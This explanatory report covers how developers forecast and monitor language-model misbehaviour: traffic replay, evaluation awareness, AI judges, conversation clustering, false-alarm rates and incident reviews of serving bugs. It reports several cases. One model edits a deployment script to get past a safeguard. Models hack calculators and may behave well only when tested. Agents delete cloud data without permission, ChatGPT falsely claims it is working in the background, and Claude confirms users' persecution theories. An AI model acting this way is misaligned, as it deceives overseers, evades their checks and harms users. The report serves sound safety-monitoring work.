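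Engineers have less control over changes in traffic. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. They also warn that their results come from a series of similar models. A model with major new abilities could attract requests unlike any in the old traffic.

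### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, can make test results misleading. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in training.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying) for statements that it was in an alignment test. Finally, they counted metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is overseen or graded.

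| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model mostly recognised traditional evaluations by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Even in a realistic test, the model should therefore be expected to label at least about 5% of conversations as tests.

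These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own past conversations. In a test before release, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might detect from the difference in style that it is being tested, and this comparison could not show whether that happens.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on the world outside the conversation. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services. The developer usually cannot recreate those files and services exactly, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

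Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to write the response that each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.5. The simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
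- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. The result also depends on the judge's skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, later judged replays of newer models and picked the simulated version only about 42% of the time.

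Realistic tools also need to fail in realistic ways. In an online discussion of the study, Williams and colleagues say that tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them can make a model suspect that it is being tested. This happens in real use as well as in replays.

### Use in later releases

After publishing experimental replay estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI made the method a regular part of its release reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real traffic, so that faults in the replay environment affect both models and partly cancel out. OpenAI predicted from this comparison that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a lenient statistical threshold, at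 which about one in ten unchanged categories would by chance appear to have changed.

The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. The environment had been a poor guide to this behaviour two releases earlier, so only real traffic could confirm that the behaviour was gone. OpenAI changed its replay software too much after GPT-5.5 to compare its forecasts for that model fairly with the real rates. It therefore did not carry out the fifth step of the method, the check after release, for GPT-5.5, but it has said it will prioritise such checks.

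For coding agents, the replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. This is some evidence that the method can work for agents, at least inside the company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite change for the next flagship model. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception after a safeguard stopped it from deploying unreviewed code.

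The halving is hard to interpret, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, though OpenAI notes that the 0.76% is not directly comparable because several models produced that traffic. The news outlet Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

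Excluding those tasks removes only the cases where the model expressed its awareness. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and the graders in the replay relied on that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see.

No other large AI developer appears to have published forecasts of this kind. The closest project is a pilot in which Anthropic analysed about 250,000 real conversations with its Claude models for each of three outside groups: researchers at Stanford, researchers at Oxford and the independent evaluator METR. The pilot examined replies users had already received, so it did not predict how an unreleased model would behave.

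### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot run OpenAI's version of the method because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, instead. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct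 from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were more than a year old when that model came out. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected to agents and tools than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

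Researchers can also use a public dataset to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. WildChat may therefore capture something about how models behave when more is at stake. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores could themselves depend largely on ordinary faults such as hallucination. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

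### Failures too rare to replay

A replay can only find failures that occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure. The researchers assume their audit is reliable once a failure appears ten times, which would take about 100 million conversations.

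In its own experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for these. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use importance sampling, which would oversample the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. Extreme-value forecasting might also help by extending the results of a replay to rarer prompts. Neither approach would be enough for a failure that arises only when people use a new feature, if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use that feature.

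## Finding unknown failures in live use

Some failures appear only once people start using a new model or feature, so after release developers keep looking for problems that no test covers. They find some through users' ratings and public complaints, and others by reading samples of conversations. Some developers now also have AI models read far more conversations and group the problems they find.

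### Ratings, complaints and hand-read samples

Claude users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company then stores the whole conversation for up to five years, including what led up to the answer. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that seem especially helpful or especially bad, so the rated conversations are a skewed sample.

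Public complaints can show that many people are having the same problem, but a screenshot rarely includes the whole conversation or the product's settings, so engineers have to reproduce the failure themselves. Anthropic describes how teams without automated evaluations wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand and cannot tell a real decline in quality from noise. Reproducing a failure by hand is nearly hopeless when the same prompt triggers it only very rarely.

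Reading a random sample of conversations can reveal failures that no one has complained about. *AI Evals*, a guide for people who build AI products, calls this error analysis. A reader can notice problems nobody had thought to list, but is unlikely to find rare ones. If 35 in every million conversations contain a certain failure, someone who reads 1,000 has about a 3% chance of seeing it. Reading many more is rarely practical because of the volume of messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) also points out that some of the content would distress reviewers and that much of it is private.

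### Following the user's mood

AI judges can read far more conversations than people can. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened. Without being told which failures to expect, the judge assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain each change. It quoted its evidence and scored the severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. Models then grouped the diagnoses by theme.

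One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant clearing cells in certain columns or removing entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The macro could have passed a test that only checked whether it ran. The mistake became clear when the user explained what had gone wrong.

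In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours and grew more frustrated. ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not do the work, and the judge identified its earlier statements as false because later ones contradicted them. A grader that saw only the first promise might have found nothing wrong with it.

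Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood can help reviewers find failures, but checking only those conversations could miss most of them. For example, if the mood worsened in 10% of conversations and these had twice the failure rate of the rest, they would contain only about 18% of all failures.

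To check the method, Sheahan compared the problems the judges found in different models. Compared with GPT-4o's problems, GPT-5's more often involved tone and less often involved untrue statements. This matched public feedback and OpenAI's release notes, so the judges were picking up real differences, but ones OpenAI already knew about. Sheahan does not report how many of the failures were new to the company.

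### Grouping conversations by content

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, starts with what conversations are about instead of how users react. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

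An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps. Another model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

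Clusters can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but an investigation showed the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In October 2024, the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It then used Clio to look for risks its red teaming had not anticipated.

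Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find faults in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. They had a separate model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers often flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

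Clio is poor at finding rare failures, as its creators acknowledge. A failure that occurs in 35 of every million conversations would appear three or four times in a run of 100,000. If the minimum cluster size were 50, Anthropic would need about 1.4 million conversations to find enough examples. Even then, the failures would form a cluster only if the model described them in similar terms. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

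Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for the pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will always name one, however trivial. For example, a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", much like the zero on Sheahan's scale. It also advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common a problem is, and to use clusters only to understand what the problem looks like.

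The accuracy of such clusters is also uncertain. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, but the categories were topics, and Anthropic cautions against applying its published accuracy figures to judgements about a model's behaviour. It also found that a badly worded question can lead to misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. For this reason, it withheld the results of one of the Oxford researchers' questions.

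Smaller companies can build a similar system from standard topic-modelling software. *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026) describes how to turn the logs of a support chatbot or coding assistant into a map of failure types and monitor it over time.

### Why most flagged conversations are false alarms

When a failure is very rare, even an accurate grader raises far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 35 of every million conversations contain a failure, which is a tenth of the rate that OpenAI measured for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4's replies. The grader catches 90% of failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations:

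Real failures flagged: 35 × 0.9 ≈ 32

Harmless conversations flagged: 999,965 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The grader flags about 1,030 conversations, but only about 3% of them contain a failure (the grader's precision). Catching every failure would add only three or four real cases, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 24%.

A grader's test results can hide this problem. Sheahan compared judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming examples, in which failures were more common than in normal use. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. The stronger models found more of the failures, gave severity scores closer to those of human experts, and had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

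The ranking is informative, but the scores would not carry over to real traffic. The grader in the example would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of 0.95 on a test where half the conversations contained failures, but its F1 score in real traffic would be 0.06.

A few errors can also distort a very low measured rate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. That is about five conversations, so two or three false alarms would change the result considerably.

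### Second reviews and stratified samples

A second review removes many of the false alarms. A cheap model screens all the conversations, then a stronger model or a person examines the ones it flags. If the second reviewer recognises 90% of the real failures among the 1,030 flagged conversations and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for failures, about 38 conversations remain, of which 28 are real failures. The improvement is much smaller if the screening model and the second reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

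In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest.

The filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the rest never reached the larger model. Over 95% of that model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a lenient standard, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

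Stratified sampling divides conversations into groups with different expected failure rates and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe risks in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. OpenAI's related method, LASER, uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to choose the conversations most worth evaluating.

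Suppose a risky group makes up 1% of a million conversations but contains 28 of the 35 failures. The table compares running the original grader on this group with the other approaches.

| Approach | Flagged | Real failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, all conversations | 1,030 | 32 | 3% |
| Second reviewer accepts 1% of false alarms | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Second reviewer accepts 10% of false alarms | 128 | 28 | 22% |
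| One grader, risky group only | 35 | 25 | 72% |

Stratification also makes reading by hand more productive. Reviewers who read 2,000 conversations from the risky group would expect to find five or six failures, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain none. But developers still need to check the other 990,000 conversations, since they may be wrong about where the risk lies. If they read a random 2,000 of those and found no failures, there could still be almost 1,500 among the 990,000, by the rule of three.

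### Harm that users do not report

Searches for failures that rely on complaints or worsening moods miss users who are happy with answers that harm them. In some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude told users that their elaborate theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". About one in 1,300 conversations contained a severe case of Claude potentially distorting someone's view of reality. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 severe cases.

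Conversations with moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers who relied on ratings would have counted many of them as successes, which is a particular problem if the ratings are also used as a reward signal in training. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or advice, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. But users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly.

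Sharma and colleagues probably undercounted the users who came to harm. They could recognise such cases only from what people wrote in the same conversation, and someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Users also cannot report failures they do not notice. A person who receives the right total has little reason to suspect calculator hacking. Sheahan's judges found some failures that users seemed unaware of, but only in conversations where the mood had worsened anyway.

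The person harmed may not be in the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user write a message pressing someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls finding this case a fortunate catch. The judge examined the conversation only because the user seemed distressed, so a calm scammer would not have triggered the same search.

Judges can find more of these cases by reading conversations regardless of the user's mood, as Sharma and colleagues' models did, but they are limited to what the conversation contains. If a model falsely reports saving a file, a judge without access to the tool's records may be unable to detect this.

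### Conversations that engineers cannot search

Privacy rules exclude many conversations from these searches. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose whether the company could use their chats to improve its models and safeguards. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to software that connects to Claude directly. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allowed it, and the outside studies with Anthropic Insights included no Team, Enterprise or API data.

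Old conversations may also have been deleted by the time someone knows what to look for. Anthropic keeps Claude conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. Risky conversations became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were giving ratings, or because better models made fewer basic mistakes for users to report.

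Companies may also let models analyse conversations that their employees cannot read, which makes the models' judgements harder to check. In an earlier study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human labels only for conversations that users chose to share, for example by reporting a bug. Claude may be less accurate on conversations people prefer to keep private.

Researchers disagree about whether these tools protect privacy well enough. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published clusters and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit assumed too weak an attacker and that such tools need formal privacy guarantees.

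The conflict is sharpest for business customers with zero data retention, whose data Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company struggles to detect stolen login details without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. It also warns that more capable models bring a greater risk of misbehaving on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it plans to address this by storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and running the safeguards there.

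## Tracing intermittent faults in serving software and product settings

A fault in the serving software or the harness can produce bad answers even though the model's weights have not changed, and an engineer who repeats a failed request may get a good answer. Two of Anthropic's incident reviews describe how its engineers traced such faults, one from September 2025 on the software that serves Claude and one from April 2026 on the settings and harness of Claude Code. In both cases, three separate faults overlapped and users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

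### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month and found three faults.

| Fault | Main period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers meant for long ones | August 5 to September 4 | Worse answers |
| A misconfiguration corrupted tokens | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
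| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | August 26 to September 4 (September 12 for the Opus 3 model) | The most probable token was sometimes missing |

Engineers can start by comparing the dates of recent changes with the dates of complaints. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change sent far more requests to the wrong machines, but because it seemed routine, the engineers did not immediately connect it with the complaints. All three faults were active from August 26 to September 2, so the engineers could not have traced the complaints to one change or ended them with one fix.

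Engineers can also compare symptoms and error rates across platforms. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corrupted tokens never appeared on Bedrock or Vertex AI, which suggests a cause specific to Anthropic's own servers. Misrouting affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Such comparisons help only if engineers know which platform each complaint came from. Without that information, Anthropic saw the different symptoms and rates as a random decline.

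The corrupted tokens were the easiest fault to recognise. A performance optimisation occasionally assigned high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Why misrouting hit some users so hard

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why short requests got worse answers on these servers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

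Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests go to the wrong server. That makes 400 bad requests with or without "sticky" routing, but sending follow-up messages to the same server could concentrate them among fewer users.

| Routing | Users affected | Bad requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for every request | about 331 | 1.2 on average |
| Each user always stays on one server | about 8 | 50 |

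If each request were routed independently, a third of users would get one or two poor answers and might not notice. If each user's requests always went to the same server, eight users in 1,000 would find Claude consistently worse and the rest would see nothing wrong. Anthropic's routing fell between these cases, because a follow-up was likely but not certain to reach the same server.

Counting failures per user or per conversation would distinguish between these cases and show that the confident complaints and the equally confident denials could both be right.

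### How a workaround hid a compiler bug

The third fault was in the software that picks each token. This software uses an operation called top-k to find the most probable tokens, then draws one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

Finding the most probable tokens is hard because the many chips that share a model have to exchange data to produce one ranking. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally lost the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround for that case.

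The cause was a difference in rounding. Anthropic's models compute probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that processes them is designed to work in a 32-bit format with about seven digits. A setting that was on by default let Google's compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, save time by keeping some calculations in 32 bits.

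In an invented example, token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4008. In 32 bits, A is ahead. In bf16, the possible values near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to about 0.4004 and the tokens tie. One operation may then treat A as the most probable token while another treats B as the most probable. When the software combines their results, it can drop A from consideration.

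Anthropic's engineers demonstrated the cause with a minimal reproducer, the smallest program that still shows a fault. A reproducer leaves out the model, the users' conversations and most of the serving software, so few possible causes remain. The one they added to their code on August 11, 2025 showed that the compiler was behaving as designed. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that every operation would use the same precision.

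On August 26, the company deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, which the workaround had been hiding by accident.

The second bug was in the top-k operation itself. Anthropic used an approximate version that was much faster than an exact search and was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

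The bug was hard to study because it changed with apparently unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran before or after it and even whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually wrote another reproducer and sent it to the Google team that had developed the operation. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs), which suggested that the program's logic was sound and the fault was specific to TPUs.

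Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. Users of Opus 3 then reported problems consistent with the bug, so the company rolled back the code there on September 12. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code for that model as a precaution. A rollback can be the right decision on much weaker evidence than a diagnosis requires, since returning to a version that worked usually has few downsides.

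The engineers fixed the fault permanently by switching to an exact top-k search and doing more of the calculation in 32 bits. During the investigation, they found that the exact search was no longer prohibitively slow, so the original reason for the approximation had largely gone. The workaround had removed the symptoms that might have led someone to reconsider the approximation.

### Why a healthy system also gives different answers

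The bug depended on batch size, which can also change the answers of a correctly working system. Different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, are therefore not proof of a fault.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 20, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 120, then rounds 120.4 down to 120 twice. If it instead adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 120 and 0.8, and rounds the total of 120.8 up to 121.

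*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of requests can change this order. A chip with only one request may split each sum between two processing units so that neither is idle. When it has four requests, it can give each unit whole sums to add from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would produce 121 when processed alone and 120 in a batch of four.

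Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced varying outputs mainly to changes in batch size, rather than to the random order in which parallel processing units finish their work, a popular explanation. Repeating an identical matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. The operations that language models normally use to generate text are also repeatable as long as the whole batch stays the same. But the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can't control or predict.

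The lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

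One changed token can alter everything after it, because each token the model generates depends on the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them under normal load. In the cases they plotted, the two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then usually diverged almost at once.

The differences can affect whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load altered a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%. The average score need not fall, because wrong answers can also become right.

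Rounding mostly matters when two tokens are almost equally probable, but the bug in Anthropic's top-k operation could remove a token that was far more probable than the rest. An engineer can tell the two apart by looking at the probabilities at the point where two answers diverge. A narrow gap between the leading tokens suggests ordinary rounding, and a wide gap suggests a fault.

### Making answers repeatable

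Serving software can avoid this variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, which is called batch invariance. Its main disadvantage is slower generation, since the fastest order for one request is not the fastest for a hundred. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program, compared with about 62% for the lab's version. The overhead can still be high. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed a repeatable answer to ten that did not, SGLang had to process all 11 in the slower mode. Its total output fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

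Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the cost:

- Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, then recheck them in groups of a fixed size and redo any that do not match. Only requests that need repeatable answers pay for the check.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then fill every batch with dummy entries to the same size while the model writes its answers. The chip can keep using its fast methods because the size never changes.
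- Xin and colleagues observed that many fast methods are already repeatable and that the variation comes from switching between them. They fix the choice in advance for each type of workload. In tests on two models, this added 4% to 17% to the time per token.

Developers have also begun to use batch invariance in commercial-scale models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant calculations throughout training and use. The model's developers say the approach causes little loss of speed and helps with debugging.

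When answers are repeatable, engineers can run the same request in batches of different sizes and treat any difference in the answers as a bug. vLLM is another popular serving program, and its documentation page *Batch invariance* lists this kind of debugging among the main uses of its repeatable mode. But a repeatable mode often replaces fast calculations with slower ones, so a fault in the fast version may disappear when the mode is on, much as Anthropic's bug changed when debugging tools were running. If the fault does disappear, that suggests it is in one of the parts the mode replaced.

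None of these methods makes answers identical on different types of hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact repetition only when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips all stay the same. Zhao and colleagues make a similar reservation. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so its engineers have to compare the quality of many answers from each platform rather than check that the answers match.

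After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. Its earlier evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, since a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that real requests are going to a different one.

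### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next series of faults was in the product around the model. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three changes that affected different users at different times.

| Change | Active | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
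| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | Worse coding |

At high reasoning effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's internal tests but was much faster for most tasks, so the company made medium the default. It told users about the change and later made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default.

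The change to medium effort was a deliberate trade-off. Tests had measured a loss of quality before users complained, but Anthropic misjudged how much the loss would matter to them. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team at first defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

The change to old reasoning was meant to be harmless. Claude Code normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to the model on each turn, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. The servers temporarily cache their work on the conversation to avoid repeating it each turn. After an idle hour the cached work is gone, and the servers must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case that Cherny described, in which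 a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses a significant part of their allowance on one message.

Anthropic decided that Claude Code should remove old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour, to leave less text to process. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If Claude wrote one block per turn, then by the tenth turn after the break it could see only one of the nine blocks written since the break. A message that arrived while Claude was using a tool also counted as a new turn, so Claude could lose the reasoning behind the task it was working on.

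The bug also made the cache less useful, because the text kept changing. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Someone sorting complaints by symptom would probably have put forgetfulness and high usage in different groups.

An existing alarm might have provided a clue. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a Claude Code team member as saying that the team monitored how often the cache worked and declared an incident if the rate fell too low. Anthropic does not say whether this alarm went off. The overall rate may have changed too little to trigger it, since the bug affected only sessions idle for over an hour.

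### Why reviews, tests and staff missed the caching bug

The bug passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code without noticing the bug. Once investigators focused on the problem, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Tests missed the bug partly because it required an unusual sequence of events. A test that started a new session, gave Claude a task and checked the result would have passed. To catch the bug, a test had to leave a session idle for an hour (or simulate the delay), resume it and continue for several turns. A test that stopped after the first turn after resuming would also have passed, because clearing the reasoning once was the intended behaviour.

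Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, which many users disputed. In a comment on Anthropic's review, the programmer Simon Willison said he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Willison is a heavy user and may not be typical, but a company can measure how often its users return to a session after an hour and use that to decide whether its tests should cover idle sessions.

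The bug was also hard for a reviewer to see in any one part of the code, because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs use Claude) and the model's reasoning feature.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug still harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore failed to find the bug even when they tested a version meant for the public. To reproduce a reported fault reliably, they would have needed to match the user's software version, experimental settings and session history, as well as the prompt.

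Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version the public uses. This reduces the differences between internal and external use, but it will not help with faults that depend on habits the staff do not share.

### Testing an AI reviewer on an old bug

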